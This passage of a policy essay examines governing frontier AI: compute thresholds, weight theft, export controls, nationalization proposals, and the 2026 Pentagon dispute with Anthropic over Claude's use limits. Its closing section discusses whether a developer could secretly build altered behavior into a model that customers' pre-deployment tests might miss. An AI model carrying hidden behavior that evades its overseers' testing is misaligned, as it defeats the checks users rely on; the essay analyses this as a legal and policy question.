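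| Model weights | Only while the owner keeps them private | No | No, because nobody can count the copies | Yes | Only if someone has tuned them on military data |
| Training data | Mostly no | No | Yes, but the quantity reveals little | Yes | Only in the small sets used for fine-tuning |
| Algorithmic secrets | Partly | No | No | Partly, because rivals can rediscover them | No |

Training data and algorithmic secrets are weak candidates for this boundary because both are information, which can be copied without removing the original. Good training methods are scarcer than data. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them into a secret program without anyone noticing. But companies and smaller groups keep publishing research, and a rival who lacks a method can discover it independently or make up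 for it with more chips.

Secrecy law protected bomb designs, but it worked alongside controls on material. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, compares nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It concludes that non-physical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones, and that secrecy and intellectual property rules are often necessary but not sufficient. Four cases can't prove a rule, and Vermeer chose these partly because people were already offering them as models for AI. Encryption fits this conclusion well. The United States treated strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, but programmers abroad could write the same mathematics into their own products, and the government had dropped most of the controls by 2000.

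### Why compute is the best candidate

Compute depends on a large physical industry. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips. They rely on a handful of suppliers for fast memory and on one company, ASML in the Netherlands, for the machines that print the smallest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Hickey suggests that governments could trace these machines much as inspectors trace uranium.

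Large training sites are also hard to hide. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most AI runs on. Most of the world's AI computing power is in fairly few large data centers, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect.

Regulators can also calculate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the running time. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40 percent of that speed, 30,000 of them would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 96 days. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the dates could work out an upper limit on the compute the owner had used for training.

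Vermeer thinks a broad international structure like the nuclear one could suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that governments can monitor. Frontier training meets these conditions today, but the industry could become less concentrated. Barnett does not expect a new way of making chips soon, because such processes have taken decades to mature. He worries more about chips that companies have already sold.

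### What compute cannot show

The main objection to using chips as the boundary is that they have no equivalent of enrichment. A data center's chips do the same arithmetic whether they are training a model for a bank, a drug company or an army. Monitoring might eventually distinguish training from inference (running a finished model), but both have civilian and military customers.

A boundary based on the most advanced chips would also miss much of military AI. Hickey notes that armed forces often value durability, security and reliability above speed, and that the AI they already used in 2024 needed far less compute. He expected even their general models to run mostly on older types of chip. A compute rule would therefore cover a company training a customer-service model but could miss a firm writing missile guidance software.

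Compute can therefore show who is building frontier models, but not what the models are for. Some advocates of compute controls propose plans that don't require sorting civilian models from military ones. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, describes one in which governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters into monitored data centers and track new chips. Military secrecy is still a problem, because a government may refuse to let rivals count the chips in its military data centers, and the rivals then can't be sure that a count of its other chips is meaningful.

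### How a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less training compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that took C FLOP to train at the start would take C / r^t after t years. With r = 3, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. With r = 6, it would take about 2.8 × 10^24.

| Yearly reduction in compute | FLOP needed after two years for what took 10^26 | Time until it takes less than 10^25 |
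|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10 times | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

The older estimates cluster near the second row. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three of about 3 to 4 times a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, gives 2 to 6 times a year.

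Newer estimates are higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of ability. It measures how much extra compute raises ability by comparing models from the same family, where the developer changed the size of the training run but kept the method the same. It attributes any further gain among the leading models to better methods or data. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls 6-fold each year, with a range from 1 to 50. The result depends heavily on which family is used to measure the effect of compute. One generation of Meta's Llama models gives 4-fold a year, and a later generation gives 20-fold.

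In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. Anson Ho, who wrote it and also led the benchmark study, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy before anyone can use them to track a long trend.

The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the author drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold in an average weighted by the author's own judgment. After taking earlier work into account, the author expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an interval from 2 to 200. These figures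 measure how little compute a latecomer needs to match an earlier leader. A latecomer can train on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut the leader did not have, so the figures are a poor measure of scientific progress. They are still relevant to a threshold, which has to account for latecomers too.

One study suggests that the erosion may slow as the amounts of computing get smaller. Efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 were estimated at 22,000-fold, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Even after adding estimates from other work, they could explain less than 100-fold at small scale, or at most about 1.5 times a year. They argue that most of the rest came from a few changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training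 run, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, a small group with few chips gains much less from new methods than the headline rates suggest.

But their experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and they extrapolated the results to 10^23. As Epoch AI notes in its post, they also gave little attention to better data and post-training, which may account for much of the recent progress. Their finding also would not keep a 10^26 FLOP threshold steady, since gains at that scale could still be large.

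The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not keep falling like this. If it fell 3-fold each year, the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kilograms would be less than 900 grams after two years, and at 6-fold it would be about 220 grams. Weapon designers did learn to use less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb held, but physics limits how much less they can use, so the IAEA can keep one figure for decades. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, calls a significant quantity of compute "a moving target".

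### The lines that governments have drawn

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

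The EU AI Act's FLOP threshold does not separate civilian from military models. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of the model's FLOP count.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year. A regulator who wants the threshold to cover only the leading models has to raise it at about that rate, while one who wants to keep covering models of the same ability has to lower it 3-fold a year or more. The European Commission can change the threshold under Article 51(3) of the Act, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the Act gives no formula for doing so. One proposal would raise it to 10^26.

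Ranking models by training compute already puts some in the wrong order of ability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch's index of general ability. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 is therefore above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk, while the more capable Kimi K2.5 is below it. Kimi K2.5 also scores level with Grok 4, which xAI released half a year earlier using about 86 times as much compute, according to an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

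Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical way to check the reported figures or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that neither the European nor the American threshold counted inference compute, although some models solve harder problems when they run for longer.

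Experts do not agree even roughly on how much training compute a treaty should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a level above which governments would ban training. Those levels differ by a factor of 1,000, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. By contrast, the disputed estimates in 1974 of how much plutonium a terrorist's bomb would need differed by a factor of about two.

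Export rules on chips have drawn a firmer boundary, because customs officers can stop a physical object. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and rewrote the test for which chips are covered a year later. The new test scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An exporter needs a license to send China a chip that scores 4,800 or more, such as the H100, which scores about 15,800. Some lower-scoring chips also need a license if they are fast enough for their size.

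Nvidia responded to the early versions of the export rules by designing weaker chips that were still allowed. The line has since moved for political reasons too. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, which has about the same performance score as the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

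The department's stated aim was to slow China's military modernization, but the performance test sorts mainly by country. Hickey calls the regulation of compute "a coarse tool" because it usually reduces civilian and military capacity together. Some chips are also smuggled past the controls, leaving no formal records. Barnett warns that enough of them could support a large unmonitored training run, even if most chips stay in known places. In June 2026 Washington applied export controls to a model itself, through an order that treated access to it as an export.

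### Why weights do not behave like material

Controls on training stop mattering once training is over, because the result is a file. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that much in a little over two hours.

An inventory check can reveal that plutonium is missing from a plant, but not that someone has copied a company's model weights, because the company still has the originals. The company can discover the theft only by detecting the copying, for example in its network traffic, or by finding the copy in someone else's hands.

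Even an honest owner can't prove that no copy of a model remains. Training spreads the weights across many chips, and developers save copies during the process in case something fails. An insider could have taken one at any point. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". South Africa, which dismantled the small nuclear arsenal it had built, could show inspectors its uranium and let them compare it with the production records, but no government could do the same with a deleted model.

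A stolen model that took tens of thousands of GPUs to train can run on only a few, a cluster far too small for a satellite to notice. A thief with a few GPUs can run far fewer copies than a company with a large data center. That matters for jobs that need thousands of copies working at once, but much less for someone who needs one good answer about a weapon or a software flaw.

Some developers publish their models' weights, so others do not need to steal them. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that these open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of 3 months. In May 2026 it estimated that they had trailed the best closed models, whose weights are private, by 4 months since January. Its latest figure, from October 2026, is 6 to 7 months but covers only cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the strongest open-weight model by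 that measure.

Government testers have reached similar results. AISI tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and found it 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, while earlier open-weight models had trailed by 6 to 10 months. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, judged the same model "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Both findings can be true, because a lag of a few months can be a large gap in ability when the frontier moves this quickly.

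Test scores may also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. But an attacker can do harm with a model that is months behind the best. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users.

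Keeping weights private therefore delays the spread of a given ability by some months, perhaps longer for the most dangerous skills. The delay can't be permanent, because another developer can train and publish a comparable model. An American law requiring American developers to guard their weights would not have kept GLM-5.3 off the internet, because its developer, Z.ai, is a Chinese company.

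## What changes when private companies build the technology?

A government that wants to control chips, weights or training methods has to work through the companies that own them. The American government did not have this problem with the atomic bomb, because it owned the laboratories, the factories and, at first, all the fissile material in the country.

### Who owned what

The AEC hired companies and universities to run its sites. General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The contractors employed the staff, but the government paid the bills and owned the buildings, the equipment and the results. When General Electric gave up Hanford in the mid-1960s, the AEC handed the work to other contractors and kept the site.

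Power companies leased their fuel from the AEC until a law of 26 August 1964 ended the government's monopoly on fissile material. President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called the law the most significant change to atomic energy legislation since 1954. But the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) stated that it did not diminish the AEC's power to regulate the material. Private ownership and tight control can therefore coexist. In this case, though, the government had already developed the technology and already required utilities to have licenses.

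Frontier AI developed in the opposite order from nuclear technology. Companies raised the money, built the models and sold them to the public, and governments became customers later.

| | Nuclear weapons work under the AEC | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories and plants | The government owned them | Companies own or rent them |
| Key material | The government owned all fissile material until 1964 | Companies own the chips and the weights |
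| Staff | Contractors employed most of them at government expense | Companies employ them and often give them shares |
| Money | Congress | Investors, lenders and customers |
| Buyers | The military | The public, businesses and governments |

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers and other long-lived assets in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that year. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal year 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, mostly drones. The companies' total is more than 50 times the Pentagon's, though the first includes ordinary cloud computing and the second includes aircraft. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were worth at most $200 million each.

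### What private ownership changes

In 1974 Congress could divide the Atomic Energy Commission's offices by statute. The government has no comparable program for frontier AI, so to divide that work the same way, Congress would first have to buy or seize the companies, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. A law could make each company put its military sales in a separate subsidiary, but the subsidiary would still build on the parent's general model.

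The government also has few AI experts who could staff a regulator. The NRC inherited staff who had done the same job at the AEC. An AI regulator would have to recruit largely from the companies it would regulate, which pay far more. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous writer who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier company, guesses that a researcher at the 99th percentile might earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. But the essay also describes many top researchers as already rich and more interested in the mission than in another million dollars, which could help a regulator that offered interesting work. Testing a model also takes different skills from inventing the next one, and more people have them.

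For now, the government borrows expertise from the companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, to help with cyber operations against China.

A private company can also refuse military work or set conditions on it. The AEC's builders had much less power to do so. Individual scientists could resign, but the laboratories belonged to the government. In October 1949 the scientists on the AEC's main advisory committee unanimously opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered the work to continue, and the government's laboratories built the bomb.

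The Pentagon agreed to a contract with Anthropic that prohibited using its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, which set off a public dispute with the company. One company's conditions restrain a military only if its product is hard to replace, and Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

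Conditions on use are even harder to enforce once a model's weights are public. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had turned one of Meta's open Llama models into a military chatbot, although Meta's license prohibited military use. Within days Meta announced an exception to that ban for American defense agencies and their contractors.

### What a government can make a company do

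| Lever | What the government can do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Set terms for the models it buys, and stop buying from a company that rejects them | Companies that can do without its business |
| Defense Production Act | Put its orders ahead of other customers' orders, and demand information | Probably a model that the company does not already make |
| Export controls | Block sales of chips, or access to a model, abroad | Models that foreign companies build themselves |
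| Antitrust law | Block mergers or break up a dominant company | How anyone uses a model, since each new company would still have a general one |
| Licensing | Forbid a release without approval, and attach conditions | Weights that are already public, and foreign developers outside its jurisdiction |
| Shareholding | Take a share of the profits and perhaps a vote | Daily decisions, unless the stake is large |

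These levers can also interfere with each other. Antitrust law, for example, makes rival companies wary of pooling their research, as a national AI project would require. The United States also has no licensing system for frontier models. The June 2026 executive order on frontier AI rejected one and asked companies to give the government early access voluntarily.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main law for compelling production, and Congress wrote it with steel mills and tank factories in mind. Title VII lets the government demand information, and the 2023 reporting rule for large training runs relied on it. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Act, and Rozenshtein thinks he probably meant the much stronger Title I. Under Title I the President can require companies to fill government orders first, make them accept contracts, and allocate "materials, services,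 and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. Agencies routinely use the power to put government orders first. The allocation power has seen little use since the Korean War, so courts have said little about how far it goes.

Whether an order is lawful therefore depends on what the government demands. An order for priority access to Claude, on the terms that any customer gets, would have a strong legal basis. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that it was buying an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording on allocation favors the government in this case.

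Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act's regulations normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. A court might also treat training decisions as speech, and forced retraining would then raise a First Amendment problem. In 2016 a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, though that case arose under a weaker law.

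The government may not need to win such a case, because a credible threat can change a company's behavior. The courts have not tested the threat against Anthropic. Lawfare reported that the administration appeared to have dropped it that same week and declared the company a supply-chain risk instead. The Defense Production Act is still popular with presidents. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act* that administrations of both parties use it to subsidize favored industries under an ever-wider definition of national defense. On 22 October 2026, President Trump invoked it for oil production (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*).

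The US government's newest means of influence over private companies is owning shares in them. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term, worth around $30 billion, including $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea that leading AI companies give the government 5 percent of their equity.

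In the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, a former Federal Trade Commission official says that government holdings in the AI supply chain could give leverage to a future president who wants to regulate the industry. Tad DeHaven of Cato, a libertarian think tank, worries about the opposite effect. He told CBS News, for *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams". The AEC had a similar conflict of interest, and government shares in AI companies would recreate it in financial form. A 5 percent stake would give the Treasury a reason to want those companies to grow, but it would give the government little control over what they build.

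### Should the government take over?

People who call for the government to take over frontier AI want different things from a takeover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. He argued that startups could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies and that control of such a powerful weapon belonged in a government chain of command, not with company executives. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

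A government can impose security clearances, run counterintelligence and prosecute leaks more readily than a company can. A government project would probably improve security at companies that now guard their model weights badly, but it would not guarantee secrecy. The Manhattan Project was a secret state program, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed its plutonium bomb design to the Soviet Union.

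On the left, some writers want public ownership because they distrust both the companies and their ties to the security agencies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs should not control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. After some readers took this as support for a bailout, he wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), which calls for taking the companies and paying their owners next to nothing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) makes the more limited proposal that the government could turn the companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail. It argues that they may never make a lasting profit because models are expensive to train and lose their value within months. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, looks to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public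 power company that grew out of a government dam. He describes proposals for more public management of computing, electricity and data, and for special government shares with a veto when public safety is at risk.

None of these plans would separate civilian from military AI. A national laboratory would inherit the same general model and serve both civilian and military customers. If the government also used that laboratory to promote AI and judge its safety, it would recreate the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress could then divide that single program, but it would have to fund it first.

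Critics doubt that the government will take over frontier AI development, or that it would get what it wanted by doing so. *Soft Nationalization* argues that a single government project is legally, politically and practically unlikely, because the industry has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants. In jhallard's imagined takeover, the government first forces a company to hand over an existing model, which is out of date within months. It then demands a version that doesn't refuse military requests. Senior researchers resign, investors value the company less, and the government rescues it in return for board seats and more classified work. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

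The essay's scenario is invented, and its main real example is Meta, which hired star researchers at enormous pay and had still not caught up by early 2026. The wartime bomb project is a counterexample on speed, since it produced a weapon in about three years, but its physicists had no rival employer offering similar work in peacetime. The essay also acknowledges that its argument may weaken as companies automate more of their research and depend less on people who can quit. A government could then take control without destroying what it wanted.

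Concentration of power worries people across the political spectrum. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at the non-profit Forethought, tentatively concluded in 2024 that one merged Western project would be worse than several, largely because it would concentrate so much power. Adam Thierer argues from a free-market position in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

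### What Washington has started

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The Department of Energy, which inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories, runs the mission. It connects the laboratories' data and supercomputers to AI for scientific research. Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed on as partners, but the government did not take over any of them.

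On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes these commitments as voluntary. Trump also signed an order that day that directs agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and places no duties on private parties.

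Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force". The task force will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that by December the companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors before the end of the year, and that they wanted an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

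The Cairo Review calls this kind of gradual involvement "soft nationalization". It expects the government to start with reporting and testing, then set conditions for releases, and later build classified versions with the companies. It expects outright seizure only after those steps fail or a crisis occurs, such as a Chinese breakthrough. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill on superintelligence mentions "potential nationalization", which the Cairo Review reads as contingency planning. So far the government has gained influence over the companies without becoming responsible for what they build.

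### China's policy of joining the two sectors

Xi Jinping made military–civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. The policy aims to exploit the overlap between civilian and military technology. It encourages companies, universities and the armed forces to share research, people and equipment, so that civilian advances strengthen the military and military research helps the economy.

The Chinese army does not necessarily run the country's AI companies. China's leading developers include private firms, and one analyst writing in the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in military production, though the system is secretive. By contrast, the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies already use American companies' models. The Chinese army could still use Chinese open-weight models without their developers' help, as its researchers did with Llama.

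Beijing has less need to seize a company because it can already steer one through tools such as compulsory model registration, security reviews, state purchasing and control over access to computing power. A nationalized company could also lose its best researchers and fall behind, the same risk that critics raise in the United States. The Cairo Review predicts formal takeovers only if these tools fail or there is a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan.

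An international agreement to keep civilian and military AI apart would therefore require China to abandon a declared national strategy. Nuclear inspectors never faced quite the same problem, because under the Non-Proliferation Treaty most governments promised to have no weapons program at all, and the five recognized nuclear powers could keep theirs.

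## What happened when Washington treated Claude as a security matter in 2026?

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, alongside businesses and the public. In 2026 two government departments took action over Claude on security grounds. The Defense Department declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two newer models, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Both disputes tested whether a government can address the military side of a general model without affecting the civilian side.

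### From a contract to a blacklist

Until 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two sides signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million for work across the department. Anthropic's usage policy for defense customers was looser than its public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But it always kept the bans on mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement.

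In the fall of 2025 the department wanted to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The company's general usage policy bars "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". The limits were therefore partly technical, since Anthropic had not built or tested Claude for these uses.

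Pentagon officials objected to a supplier having any say over lawful operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an active operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that, according to press reports in the court record, this was the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to that use.

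On 27 February, the day after Amodei publicly refused the department's terms, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally found the company to be a supply-chain risk under two laws, a defense procurement law and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). On 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result, Michael had written the four-page memo that justified the finding under the defense law. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

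Trump's order affected agencies and companies outside the Pentagon. On 28 February the NRC, the reactor regulator, denied a request to authorize a Claude model. Within days the National Nuclear Security Administration, which now runs the weapons work that ERDA took over from the AEC, told its teams to pause projects that used Claude. The Treasury and State departments also stopped using it. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a rival model on a Food and Drug Administration contract, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the government's actions would affect them.

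These losses are weak evidence that Claude's civilian and military uses are technically inseparable. The agencies stopped using Claude because Trump had told every agency to, and Lin later found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Meanwhile, other officials were treating the company as a partner. In April, according to news reports cited in her ruling, the NSA, which is part of the department that was removing Claude, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

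### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route to review.

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
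| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocked the designation | Anthropic had asked for a rehearing |

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the defense law's definition of a supply-chain risk. She read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The law also required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and she found no sign that he had. But she left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

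The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation during the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that at the 19 May hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools and the government's lack of trust in the company were reason enough for the designation. Those judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority in September.

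The judges rejected the free-speech claim that had succeeded in California. In their view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI safety. They also excused the department for skipping the notice that FASCSA requires, reasoning that notice would not have changed the outcome. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief to the court that one of the documents dated 3 March did not reach it until 19 March.

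The two rulings are compatible because the majority did not dispute Lin's reading of the defense law. FASCSA does not mention an adversary, and its definition of a supply-chain risk includes a broader verb, "manipulate".

### Does training still count after the developer loses access?

The legal argument rested on a technical one about how much influence Anthropic still has over Claude once it is running on military computers. Michael claimed in his memo that the company could disable the model or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two Anthropic executives answered in sworn declarations, which the government did not rebut.

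Once it supplies the model to the department or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what users type. No technical measure enforces the contract's two limits. A deployed model does not change with use. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before installing it.

The government's lawyers then dropped the claim of live control. They argued that Anthropic might instead "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", so that a future version reflected the company's moral and policy judgments. Lin gave this argument little weight. The department tests each version with prompts that imitate its planned uses and decides when to install it. The government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden fault, and conceded that Claude was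 no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Any software supplier could try to hide something in an update, so the only thing that set Anthropic apart was that officials did not trust it.

The majority in Washington ruled for the government while accepting that Anthropic might have no access to Claude after delivery. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, the judges concluded that the way the company trains Claude could still constrain military operations. "The Department reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", Katsas wrote, in a passage quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The fear was that Claude would then not do national security work the department considered authorized.

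Anthropic had argued that "manipulate" meant something like sabotage or malicious code, the kinds of threat the rest of the definition describes. The majority used the word's broader, ordinary meaning, to "arrange, operate, or control". Training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation in that sense, and RedState reports that Katsas called it a "certainty" that Anthropic would do this. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but he thought the statute made them irrelevant.

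Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA required the same malicious intent as the defense law, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). She wrote that the Act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. A customer who dislikes an open restriction can buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

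The fact that a deployed model is static therefore supports both sides. Anthropic cannot add a refusal to a copy of Claude on a military network, but a refusal Claude learned in training stays there until somebody retrains or replaces the model. The majority was right that a developer's choices outlast its access. Lin was also right that the customer can look for the effects of those choices before relying on the model, though tests only sample its behavior and can miss a rare refusal.

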